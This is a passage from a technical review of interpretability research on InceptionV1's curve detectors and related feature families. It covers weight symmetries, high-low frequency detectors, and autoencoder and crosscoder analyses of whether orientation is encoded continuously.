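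### Gaps and double-curve units

Cammarata and colleagues introduced the radial tuning curve to compare whole families. It plots tuning around a circle, with the angle giving the orientation of a drawn curve and the distance from the centre giving the unit's response. Each unit produces a petal pointing towards its preferred orientation, and an orientation that no unit covers appears as an empty wedge.

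The plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers explain them partly by the presence of "double curve" units in the same layer. These respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill the gaps, but are not among the ten. Adding them improves the layer's coverage but makes the family less uniform, because a unit with two preferred orientations is not a rotated copy of a unit with one.

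Later work confirmed the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the tests with drawn curves and found several orientations that none of the curve units responded to. She first corrected a normalization error that had significantly changed the behaviour of a software copy of the network. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, plotted the units again in *Structuring Sparsity* and also described their coverage as coarse, with gaps. Both studies used InceptionV1, so they make the measurement more reliable but don't show whether curve units in other networks leave similar gaps. Both also found that combinations of units fill most of the missing orientations, so the layer as a whole may represent orientations that the ten curve units miss individually.

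The claim that the ten units cover all orientations is therefore too strong. Their preferred orientations are spread around the full circle, but some curves fall between them. These gaps also suggest uneven spacing, since ten evenly spaced units would leave no curve more than 18 degrees from a preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues describe the family as equivariant under the cyclic group of ten rotations, "at least approximately". They need the qualification because, if the spacing is uneven, a 36-degree turn moves some curves from a preferred orientation into a gap.

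*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the radial plot outside convolutional networks, to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. In the network's second layer, each curve feature responded to a particular angle, and together the features spanned the circle. A sparse autoencoder extracted these features as combinations of units, so the result supports the broader idea of rotated curve features but does not show that single units form such a family.

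### Echoes in earlier layers

InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, the units also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. These weak responses, which Cammarata and colleagues call echoes, are absent in mixed3b.

A likely reason is that opposite curves look almost the same near their midpoints. If "(" and ")" touch at their midpoints, they share a tangent there. At a distance s along that tangent, a curve of radius R is about s²/(2R) from the tangent, so the two curves are about s²/R apart. For a radius of 60 pixels, the gap is about 0.4 pixels at s = 5 and 15 pixels at s = 30. Units that receive input from only a small part of the image would therefore separate opposite curves poorly, while later units can combine information from points farther apart.

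Results from another method also indicate that mixed3b distinguishes opposite curves. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a model to jointly describe the layer's activations for each image and its rotated and mirrored versions, using 16 rotations. The learned curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn.

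Radial tuning curves can miss what a unit detects because they are based only on drawn curves. In mixed4a, for example, unit 406 looks like an upward-facing curve detector with unexplained responses at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues consider it better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. This is why the photograph tests matter for the mixed3b family as well.

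### How similar are the ten units?

The curve units also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, an unexplained preference that the researchers call combing. They suggest it could come from common objects such as spoked wheels and clock faces with marks around the rim, or that it might help the network detect fur. The perpendicular lines might also increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings, or combing could be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. None of these explanations is clearly better than the others. The researchers also saw combing in line detectors, and in curve detectors from other models, including ones trained on Places365.

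Combing is consistent with the detectors being rotated copies, because a preference that rotates with the curve is part of the copied pattern. However, it means that "curve" is an incomplete description of that pattern.

Sensitivity to small changes is a more serious departure. In the plots of orientation against radius, thin streaks run through the triangle, and barely visible changes to a drawing can shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. The smooth bump in the joint tuning curve therefore shows only the broad trend. A curve and its rotated copy can produce noticeably different responses in the matching units, even if the units have the same broad tuning. Cammarata and colleagues report similar fragility in other families, as early as the Gabor units of conv2d1.

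The evidence supports a broad common pattern. All ten units respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and respond less as the curve turns away from their preferred orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also built artificial curve units by hand that approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

The stronger claim, that orientation is the only difference, has less support because it rests largely on comparing plots by eye. A direct test would shift the ten tuning curves until their peaks line up, then measure the remaining differences in height and width. It would also need to compare those differences with how much a single unit's response varies when a drawing changes slightly, since two units can hardly match each other more closely than one unit matches itself.

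## How are the families built from and connected to one another?

The curve units in mixed3b get much of their input from smaller curve units in mixed3a, which also come in different orientations. When two connected layers both contain rotated copies, the weights between them can repeat too. Olah and colleagues found this repetition, at least approximately, in many of InceptionV1's circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them.

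### The weight symmetry

Let a be a unit in one layer, b a unit in the next, and T a transformation such as a quarter turn. Write T(a) for the unit that detects the transformed version of a's pattern. The symmetry is

W[a → b] = W[T(a) → T(b)]

Each W is a kernel, so a rotation has to turn the grid of weights as well as exchange the units. If p is a position in the kernel, measured from its centre, the full condition is

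W[T(a) → T(b)](Tp) = W[a → b](p)

A hue shift moves nothing in the image, so in that case Tp = p and only the units change.

This condition passes equivariance from one layer to the next. Before ReLU, unit b adds up the products W[a → b](p) × (response of a at p) over all earlier units a and positions p. If the earlier layer is equivariant, turning the image moves the response of a at p to unit T(a) at Tp. The sum for T(b) on the turned image contains the same products as the sum for b on the original, so the two sums are equal. They stay equal after ReLU if both units also have the same bias, the constant each unit adds to its sum.

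Units can behave symmetrically even if their weights don't meet the condition exactly. For example, if two earlier units always have the same activation, moving some weight from one to the other changes no response. Slightly irregular weights are therefore weaker evidence against a family than irregular responses.

For a simple case, take four early curve units and four late ones, at orientations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Ignore position for now, and let the weight be +1 between units with the same orientation, −1 between opposite orientations and 0 between perpendicular ones:

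| Early unit | Late 0° | Late 90° | Late 180° | Late 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. The weight depends only on the difference between the two angles, so one row determines the other three.

The negative weights may also explain why mixed3b lacks the echoes found in mixed3a, which are weak responses to curves facing the opposite way. Suppose a curve at 0 degrees gives early responses of (1, 0, 0.3, 0), where 0.3 is the echo. The late sums are (0.7, 0, −0.7, 0), and ReLU changes them to (0.7, 0, 0, 0), so the opposite unit no longer responds. After the curve is rotated a quarter turn, the early responses are (0, 1, 0, 0.3) and the late ones are (0, 0.7, 0, 0).

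In the network, each entry in the table is a grid of weights. *Zoom In* shows 5 × 5 kernels between early and late curve units. When the two units have the same orientation, the large positive weights trace the shape of the curve itself, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. An early unit that detects a short piece of curve therefore excites the late unit when that piece lies along the longer curve, at a tangent to it. A simplified version of two such kernels looks like this:

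```
Arch             Arch after a quarter turn anticlockwise
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 1 0 0
0 1 1 1 0        0 1 0 0 0
1 0 0 0 1        0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 1 0 0
```

Early units with the opposite orientation inhibit the late unit all along the curve. If the early unit is only slightly rotated relative to the late one, the positive weights are often stronger towards one end of the curve. This makes sense because a curve's direction changes along its length, so a slightly rotated piece fits one end better than the other.

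The weight symmetry takes a simpler form when the units in one of the layers are invariant to rotation, as circle detectors are. Olah and colleagues sort circuits into three kinds:

| Kind of circuit | What the symmetry requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to equivariant | All copies of b use the same inputs, through rotated kernels | Textures to high-low frequency detectors |
| Equivariant to invariant | One unit uses all copies of a, through rotated kernels | Curves to circles |
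| Equivariant to equivariant | The weights depend on the relative orientation of the two units | Early curves to late curves |

### High-low frequency detectors

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond where fine texture meets coarse texture. They show how a network can build an oriented family from parts that have no orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents them as a test of whether researchers can understand features they would not have predicted. Many of the photographs that strongly activate the detectors show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the small head feathers of a hummingbird. But the detectors also respond to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and sometimes to a change in texture away from any object's edge.

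To test the role of orientation, the researchers drew images with fine detail (high frequency) in one half and coarse detail (low frequency) in the other. They rotated these images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. Feature visualizations optimized for variety kept showing the same contrast in frequency, so the units probably don't respond strongly to anything else.

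A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier units that already detect a change of texture in a particular direction, or it could take units that respond to fine or coarse texture at any orientation and give them opposite weights on the detector's two sides. The weights support the second. Most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 to unit 110 of mixed3a either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. One of these two groups generally responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The same groups feed the other high-low frequency detectors, but the spatial pattern of their weights is different for each detector.

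The researchers checked this grouping with a form of non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers using a few components. For detector b, the approximation is

W[a → b](p) ≈ S(p) h(a) + R(p) l(a)

Here h(a) and l(a) give the contribution of each earlier unit to the high-frequency and low-frequency components. They cannot be negative, and all the detectors in the factorization share them. S and R give the weight of each component at each position. They can have either sign and differ between detectors. A 3 × 3 kernel over the 192 units of conv2d2 has 1,728 weights, but once h and l are known, each detector needs only 2 × 9 = 18 numbers.

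A component found this way might still respond to one particular texture instead of to frequency in general, so the researchers measured both components on patches that each had a single frequency, shown at different rotations. The high-frequency component responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency component to coarse ones, mostly regardless of rotation.

In each detector, the two components have nearly opposite spatial weights: where one excites, the other inhibits. R is therefore close to −S, and the detector approximately computes

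ReLU(Σ S(p) [H(p) − L(p)])

where H and L are the responses of the two components, and the sum runs over positions. This is an edge detector applied to a map of texture instead of brightness. The researchers even note a 1-2-1 pattern in the columns of weights that resembles a Sobel filter. For example, suppose H − L is 1 in the right column of a 3 × 3 patch, 0 in the middle and −1 on the left. The four Sobel kernels K1 to K4 then give (8, 0, 0, 0) after ReLU. Turning the texture boundary by 90 degrees moves the 8 to the next kernel, just as it would with an ordinary edge.

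The architecture of InceptionV1 may make the two components look cleaner than they otherwise would. Between conv2d2 and these detectors, a 1 × 1 convolution compresses the feature maps into a few channels and a 3 × 3 convolution then combines them spatially, which resembles the factorization. However, the researchers also found similar components in models without such a bottleneck. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, the two components again have nearly opposite spatial weights. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than similar-looking units alone, because the weights could have differed.

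The two components do not explain everything. The high-frequency component in InceptionV1 also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why these colours appear in the feature visualizations. Unit 181 of conv2d2 detects a contrast between textures and already seems to have an orientation. If it passed this orientation on to unit 70 of mixed3a, the weights between the two units should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they resemble those of the high-frequency units, perhaps with a slight positive bias. The researchers suggest that unit 181 may simply respond more strongly to fine textures.

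### From texture changes to object boundaries

The next layer, mixed3b, uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to help detect the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty mixed3b units with the largest overall weights from the fifteen detectors, eight help detect boundaries in some way. Others detect shapes or textures, such as an hourglass or a texture surrounded by a different one.

Unit 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries. It receives strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors that respond to a change across a vertical line, whether the fine texture is on the left or on the right. It also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Rotating by 180 degrees swaps the two high-low frequency detectors but leaves a vertical boundary vertical, so the weight symmetry predicts that both detectors should have matching weights to unit 345.

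Adding the two detectors works like adding a Gabor filter and its negative in a complex Gabor. If x is the weighted difference in texture across the line, one detector gives ReLU(x), the other gives ReLU(−x), and their sum is |x|. The boundary unit therefore responds to the size of the change, regardless of its direction.

Negative weights from high-low frequency detectors can also be informative. Unit 314 detects a double boundary, and these detectors tend to inhibit it strongly where the object should continue without a break. A sudden change of texture there is evidence against the shape.

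A common way of displaying weights can hide connections to boundary units. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe "expanded weights", which are calculated by multiplying the weights of successive layers while ignoring or replacing the nonlinear steps between them. Suppose a fine-texture unit has a weight of +1 to one high-low frequency detector and −1 to its opposite, and a boundary unit adds both detectors with weights of +1. The expanded weight is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = 0, even though the texture unit can raise or lower the boundary unit's activation, depending on which detector is active. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in the expanded weights from conv2d2 to unit 345.

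### Circles and colour spots

Networks can also use rotated copies to build units that respond the same way at every orientation. Olah and colleagues show several green-purple colour-contrast units feeding two centre-surround units, one for green surrounded by purple and the other for purple surrounded by green.

At the right edge of a green spot on a purple background, green is on the left. At the top edge, green is at the bottom. A green-centre unit therefore needs positive weights to the right of its centre from contrast units with green on the left, and above its centre from contrast units with green at the bottom. Rotating the image moves each edge to a new position and activates a different contrast unit there, but the green-centre unit's total input stays the same. A purple-centre unit needs the same contrast units on the opposite sides of its centre.

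In this circuit, many oriented detectors feed two unoriented units, the reverse of the high-low frequency circuit, where two unoriented components feed many oriented detectors. If you write the weights as a table with one row per input and one column per output, swapping rows and columns turns one pattern into the other.

Sometimes one of these steps directly follows the other. In mixed3a, a general colour component and a black-and-white component form units that detect colour on one side and its absence on the other. These units then combine into detectors for a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse. Unit 208 of mixed3b is one of these detectors. Voss and colleagues multiplied its weights back to conv2d2, which made it easier to see that the circuit detects an absence of colour in the centre.

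Units that detect shapes are built the same way. A unit that detects small circles combines early detectors for edges perpendicular to lines drawn outwards from the centre, while a unit for diverging lines uses edges parallel to those lines. With curves as inputs, the arrangement "( )" gives a circle, and ") (" gives what Olah and colleagues call an evolute, a pattern of curves that face away from the middle.

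InceptionV1 repeats this arrangement at several sizes:

| From | To | Unit formed |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 curves | mixed3a | Small circle |
| mixed3a curves | mixed3b | Medium evolute |
| mixed3b curves | mixed4a | Large circle and large evolute |

Later units use curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and *Zoom In* presents this as evidence that the curve detectors really detect curves. The argument has some force, but it depends on having identified the later units correctly.

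A pruning method gives separate evidence that a circle unit combines different arcs. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) searches for a subcircuit, a smaller set of weights that preserves a unit's responses to selected images. For a circle unit called conv4:53, the results suggest that arcs at different rotations depend on separate subcircuits, while arcs at the same rotation but different scales share one. In a control on another unit, which responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, a random split of the image patches produced nearly the same subcircuit for each half, so the method does not find separate subcircuits for every split. We would expect the separation by rotation if the circle unit combines separate curve detectors, but it does not show that each subcircuit passes through exactly one of them.

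### Circuits between two changing families

When both layers contain transformed copies, the weight between two units depends on how they are related. Colour centre-surround units are the simplest example because their patterns differ only in hue. Olah and colleagues show two layers in which each earlier unit excites the later unit with the same hue and inhibits those with slightly different hues. Weights between very different hues are close to zero. The weight between units with hues h₁ and h₂ is a function of h₁ − h₂, just as the weight between two curve units is a function of their difference in angle.

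The function can change with depth. In early layers, very different hues inhibit each other. The researchers explain that by later layers the network has already separated these hues, so inhibition can concentrate on similar ones. The symmetry allows this change because it requires every copy to follow the same rule but doesn't specify the rule.

Circuits from colour contrasts to lines involve orientation and hue together. A line detector is excited by a colour change across the line and inhibited by a colour change along it. As a simple model, let θ be the direction in which the colour changes and ψ the orientation of the line. The weight could then be

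w(θ, ψ) = −cos(2(θ − ψ))

For a horizontal line, ψ = 0. A vertical colour change (θ = 90 degrees) then gives a weight of +1, and a horizontal change (θ = 0) gives −1. Reversing the direction of the colour change adds 180 degrees to θ but doesn't change the weight, as it should be for a line, which looks the same after half a turn.

Hue does not appear in this formula because the line detector uses colour contrasts of all hues in the same way. The circuit therefore maps one rotated family to another but removes the variation in hue. A purple object on green and a blue object on yellow can both strengthen the detector's response to the line between object and background.

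Fel and colleagues interpret the curve units as partial views of one continuous representation of orientation, rather than as a separate feature for each orientation. Weights that depend only on relative angle could fit either interpretation, since such weights could also connect samples of a continuous representation.

### Dog heads facing left and right

Reflection circuits follow the same equation, with a left-right flip as T. A simple example is the pair of units that detect a human beside an animal. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where the human should be and inhibit it on the other. Other inputs, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. Flipping one unit's spatial weights left to right gives its partner's weights.

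*Zoom In* describes a longer circuit for dog heads, in which separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other at each step before later units combine them.

Suppose the left-facing pathway has an activation of 1 and the right-facing pathway 0.4. If inhibition subtracts each pathway's activation from the other's, the results are 0.6 and −0.6, and ReLU changes the negative value to 0. Adding the two outputs gives the combined unit an activation of 0.6. Two equal activations, such as (1, 1), would cancel to (0, 0). The combined unit therefore responds to left or right but not to both equally, which is why *Zoom In* compares the circuit to the logical operation "exclusive or". In a real network, the weights may not cancel equal activations completely.

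The spatial weights also distinguish the two directions. Units that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. In the unit that combines both directions, the areas of excitation extend from the centre towards different sides, so that the snouts can meet at the same point. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training produced this arrangement, because a network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

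This account covers only part of the wiring, because detectors for eyes, snouts and other parts also influence the later head detectors more directly. However, the network made errors after Olah removed a right-facing detector. This suggests that the separate directions matter to the network's answers, which a picture of the weights alone could not show.

### From Gabor filters to curves

The curve circuit starts with the striped filters of the first layer. Rohin Shah summarizes the sequence in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a publication about research on AI safety:

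1. Gabor filters combine into "proto-lines", the beginnings of line detectors.
2. Proto-lines combine into lines and early curves.
3. Lines and early curves combine into the full curve detectors.

At each step, a unit has positive weights from earlier units that detect shapes tangent to its own. For example, a line unit in conv2d2 excites an early curve unit in mixed3a at positions where the line is tangent to the curve. Each type of unit comes in rotated copies, so the same rule applies at many orientations.

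The artificial curve units in *Curve Circuits* follow this sequence. Olah built the first version, and Cammarata expanded it. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, producing a network with about 50,000 parameters. According to Shah, one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network.

The artificial units respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, which is strong evidence that the described sequence is enough to detect curves. A network built from a mistaken account of the weights would probably have failed. But Olah had studied the original circuit beforehand, so the experiment does not show that someone could have worked out the same weights independently. Other weights might also produce similar curve units.

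The artificial network's handwritten weights reproduce the geometry of the curve circuit better than its behaviour on photographs. Shah notes that the network is not robust to colour and texture, whereas the curve units in InceptionV1 respond to curves in many colours and textures. *Curve Circuits* mentions a separate investigation of how shape units gradually take in more complex texture inputs from layer to layer. These inputs may be one source of the InceptionV1 units' robustness, and the colour contrasts that feed line detectors may be another.

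### How much does the symmetry simplify?

Shah estimates that equivariance reduces how much there is to understand in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50. Once we understand how one curve unit works, we can understand the others by changing the orientation. Olah and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with a computer program that repeats the same function in many places. A reader needs to understand that function only once.

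Shah does not explain how he arrived at 50, and weight symmetry alone gives a smaller number for the ten curve units. A group of N transformations can make each weight equal to at most N − 1 others, so ten rotations reduce the number of separate weights by at most a factor of 10. Including ten reflections raises the limit to 20. Reaching 50 would require more transformations or other regularities, such as the tangent rule that recurs from layer to layer. The estimate is best read as a rough measure of how much easier the researchers' explanation becomes.

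The saving also depends on finding the families, which took considerable work, and on individual units having few exceptions of their own.

### Were the examples chosen for clean weights?

Olah and colleagues say they chose the four curve units in their example for clean weights and even spacing, to make the pattern easier to see. They also chose the colour units in the hue circuit for their simple connections. Other colour units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complex weights.

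These examples help explain the symmetry but cannot show how common it is. The curve example includes only four orientations, 90 degrees apart, while mixed3b has ten curve units whose preferred orientations are unevenly spaced. Quarter turns also fit the pixel grid exactly, which makes them easier cases than most of the rotations in the full family.

Two of the sources provide some checks against selective examples. The catalogue of early units lets readers open any unit and see its weights to the 50 units it connects to most strongly in each neighbouring layer. The high-low frequency study covers a whole family and recovers its two components in other networks. For the remaining circuits, Olah and colleagues mostly show pictures of weights and do not measure how much of each family's weights the symmetry explains. One could measure this by rotating the kernels of all members to the same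 orientation, averaging them, and calculating how much of the original weights the average reproduces.

Small weights are harder to judge because researchers usually look at only the largest ones. Suppose a unit has one input with a weight of 1 and 400 inputs with weights of 0.05, all with an activation of 1. If the small weights have the same sign, they contribute 20 in total. Even with random signs, their sum would typically have a magnitude of about 1, the same as the strong input's contribution. *Zoom In* describes a long tail of small weights in the curve circuit whose role the researchers do not understand. Voss and colleagues also do not know how much such weights contribute to the computation, but suspect they could be important where units respond to several unrelated things.

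## Are the copies separate features or samples of one continuous code?

The ten curve units in mixed3b miss some orientations, but combinations of units respond to most of those. One explanation is that the layer contains a separate feature for each of many orientations, with some in single units and others spread over several. Another is that the layer represents orientation as one continuous quantity, with each unit responding to part of its range. In that case, the activations for curves at all orientations form a feature manifold, here a closed loop in the space of the layer's activations, and the ten units are samples of it.

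### Curve features between the units

Gorton searched for features with sparse autoencoders. At each image position, the activations of a layer form a vector x with one entry per unit. The autoencoder approximates this vector as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, which is never negative. Training reduces the error of the approximation together with a penalty on the feature activations, so only a few features are active at once. A direction can involve many units, which is how the method can find features that no single unit represents.

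She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with strong activations because most positions show background and produce weak ones. She then tested the learned features on drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested the curve units. Some features closely matched known curve units, and others responded to orientations between those the known units covered.

A combination of units can prefer an orientation that none of its members prefers. Suppose one unit responds to a curve at orientation θ with cos θ and another with cos(θ − 60°). Their sum is

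cos θ + cos(θ − 60°) = 2 cos 30° cos(θ − 30°) ≈ 1.73 cos(θ − 30°)

which peaks at 30 degrees, halfway between them. This only works if some unit responds at least weakly inside the gap. Where no curve unit responds at all, the information must come from other units in the layer, such as the double-curve units.

Gorton also examined one of those, unit 359. It split mainly into three features: two that each detect a single curve and one that detects both curves. She suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. We would expect this if unit 359 takes part in two separate curve features, but the trend covers only three autoencoders.

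Other families also gained members. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which could not be categorized in the 2020 catalogue, split into features for colour contrasts, complex Gabors, and brightness gradients at several orientations. Unit 376 of mixed3b detects boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It appears to split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

Gorton presents these results as examples that she expects to be representative, but she does not test this systematically or count the curve features. In mixed3b, she trained the autoencoder only on the branch with 5 × 5 kernels because she expected each feature to stay within one branch. When she later trained on the whole layer, no feature lay entirely in that branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, and the concentrated features were disproportionately curve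 detectors. The original features remain valid, but the branch-specific autoencoder could not find features that depend on several branches.

Autoencoders also find separate features for the two members of some mirror pairs. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* gives an example in which mixed4b features for left-facing and right-facing animals both feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces. Rotating an image cannot produce intermediates between the members of a mirror pair, so the question of a continuous code mainly concerns rotation and hue.

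### Group crosscoders

An ordinary autoencoder gives no indication that two of its features are rotated copies. Gorton addressed this with a group crosscoder, which includes the transformations in its training. She used the dihedral group of order 32, which consists of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and 16 reflections. Let a(I) be the activations for image I at one position. The crosscoder receives only a(I), but it has to predict the activations for all 32 versions of the image at the corresponding positions:

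f = ReLU(Wₑ a(I) + bₑ)

[a(gI) for every g in the group] ≈ W_d f + b_d

A sparsity penalty again limits how many features in f are active. Each feature's decoder vector has 32 blocks, and block g describes the activations the layer typically produces when the image is transformed by g. Mixed3b has 480 units, so each decoder vector contains 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers.

To compare two features i and j, Gorton reorders the blocks of one decoder vector as each group element requires, and keeps the best match:

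S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two features that differ only by a rotation therefore score highly. She plotted the features with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together on a flat map. They formed clusters that largely matched the hand-sorted families. Within the cluster for divots and corners, the shapes changed gradually from angular to curved.

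Some of this agreement follows from the method. Let v(θ) be the layer's activations for a curve at orientation θ. A feature that prefers 0 degrees has the blocks v(0), v(22.5), v(45) and so on, while one that prefers 45 degrees has v(45), v(67.5), v(90) and so on. The lists match after a shift of two places, so their similarity is 1 whatever v is. In a rotated family of units, v(45) should be approximately a reordering of the units in v(0), but the similarity score reorders only the blocks, not the units. A high score therefore shows that two features respond to rotated copies of a pattern, but not that the layer represents those copies in matching ways.

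Even a network with random weights might produce high scores, so an untrained InceptionV1 would be a useful control. Gorton instead compared the crosscoder with an ordinary autoencoder, whose map had less distinct families. This comparison favours the crosscoder, because the crosscoder's similarity score ignores orientation and ordinary cosine similarity does not.

Two of the findings depend more on the network. The crosscoder's only input is the untransformed activations, so it can learn curve features at several orientations only if the layer distinguishes those orientations. The blocks within each curve feature repeated only after a full turn, so v(θ) and v(θ + 180°) differ, a difference the method does not require. None of these results can separate the two explanations, because 16 rotations could equally be samples of a continuous loop or of a set of separate detectors.

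### From cosines to harmonics

The geometry is easiest to see with idealized units. Suppose N units have evenly spaced preferred orientations θₖ and respond with cos(θ − θₖ). Each response expands to

cos(θ − θₖ) = cos θ cos θₖ + sin θ sin θₖ

so the two numbers cos θ and sin θ determine the responses of all N units. As the curve rotates, the vector of responses traces a circle in a plane. This is true for three units, ten units or a thousand. Adding units makes the circle larger (its radius is √(N/2)) but never adds a dimension.

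ReLU changes this. A unit that outputs only the positive part of the cosine has the response

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

The terms are angular harmonics, and harmonic m repeats m times in a full turn. For each m, the units' responses cos(m(θ − θₖ)) again depend on only two numbers, cos mθ and sin mθ. In a full turn, the first harmonic's part of the response vector therefore goes once around a loop in one plane, the second harmonic's part goes twice around a loop in another plane, and so on. The whole vector still traces a closed loop, but the loop no longer lies in a plane.

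The four edge responses from the Sobel example have this structure. Their sum s is the constant part, the pair (d₁, d₂) is the first harmonic, and the alternating sum t is the second harmonic.

Harmonics also simplify the cyclic weight tables between two rotated families. In such a table, the weight w depends only on the difference d between two orientations. If the units are evenly spaced and w(d) = w(−d), an input pattern cos(m(θᵢ − φ)) produces the output ŵ(m) cos(m(θⱼ − φ)), where

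ŵ(m) = Σ w(d) cos(md)

The weights multiply each harmonic by one number and never mix different harmonics. In mathematical terms, the table is diagonal in the harmonics.

For the table of early and late curve units, with its weights of +1, 0, −1 and 0, the multipliers are ŵ(0) = 0, ŵ(1) = 2 and ŵ(2) = 0. This explains how it removes echoes. The early responses (1, 0, 0.3, 0), where 0.3 is the echo, split into

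0.325 (1, 1, 1, 1) + 0.35 (1, 0, −1, 0) + 0.325 (1, −1, 1, −1)

which are the constant, first and second harmonics. The weights delete the constant and the second harmonic and double the first, which gives (0.7, 0, −0.7, 0). ReLU then removes the negative value and so creates a constant and a second harmonic again. Each layer scales the harmonics separately and then mixes them. This description is valid for any cyclic table, so it favours neither explanation.

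### Steerable filters

Image-processing researchers have long used the fact that a few fixed filters can stand in for filters at every angle. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The Design and Use of Steerable Filters*, call a filter steerable if a weighted sum of a few copies reproduces it at any orientation. The simplest example is the slope of a smooth bump. If F₀ measures the slope from left to right and F₉₀ the slope from bottom to top, then

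F_θ = cos θ F₀ + sin θ F₉₀

gives the slope in direction θ. The Sobel kernels K1 and K2 behave approximately like F₀ and F₉₀. Adding them gives a kernel for an edge that is bright at the top right, which is not one of the original four:

```
K1 + K2
 0  2  2
-2  0  2
-2 -2  0
```

A filter needs two copies for each harmonic it contains, plus one if it has a constant term. A filter with only the first harmonic therefore needs two copies, and one with a constant term and the first three harmonics needs seven.

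Steering is exact only before ReLU, which adds infinitely many harmonics, but it still offers another way to understand Gorton's gap-filling features. If the units' responses contain mainly low harmonics, a weighted sum of them can produce a detector for any orientation. Finding a direction for a particular orientation then shows that the layer contains the information, but not that training created a separate detector for that orientation.

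### One block for every orientation

Fel and colleagues tested the continuous explanation with a block-sparse featurizer, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses blocks of several directions as its basic elements. In the version they used for the curves, the directions within a block are perpendicular to one another. The model measures how far the activation vector extends along each direction, keeps the blocks with the largest total length and sets the others to zero. The values inside a block can be positive or negative. Sparsity limits how many blocks are active but not the position within an active block, so a block can represent both whether a curve is present and which way it faces.

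The researchers first tested the method on artificial data, made by adding together points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. On average, the best-matching block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape. A standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, even though they let it use as many directions as the shape required.

For InceptionV1, they allowed 16 directions per block and showed the network drawn curves at orientations around the full circle. One block stayed active at every orientation, including those in the gaps between units. The first three harmonics of the block's output accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total.

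Any repeating signal can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the researchers checked whether the higher harmonics could be noise. They gave the same block an artificial input with only the first harmonic, plus random noise as strong as the rest of the real response. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance. The higher harmonics in the real response are therefore a regular part of the network's response to curves.

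But a set of ordinary, separately tuned units would produce them too. The table compares the measured values with three simple tuning curves. Each percentage is a harmonic's share of the variance around the mean:

| Response | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ReLU(cos θ) | 84% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| ReLU(cos θ − cos 45°) | 46% | 32% | 16% | 5% |
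| InceptionV1, raw response to curves | 44% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| InceptionV1, recovered block | 59% | 18% | 12% | 7% |

The third tuning curve falls to zero 45 degrees from its peak. Shifting a tuning curve sideways does not change the shares, so they are the same for a whole family of such units, regardless of their number or spacing. The 45-degree width is arbitrary and real curve units are less regular, but the result is still close to the network's raw response. The higher harmonics show that the units are more sharply tuned than a cosine, which is consistent with both explanations.

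The block's size also limits what its full coverage shows, because 16 directions are enough to contain the ten curve units as separate axes. Variance is concentrated in the first three harmonics, which suggests that the block needs fewer dimensions, but the first three harmonics of the third tuning curve contain an even larger share, about 93%.

### Why autoencoders produce many curve features

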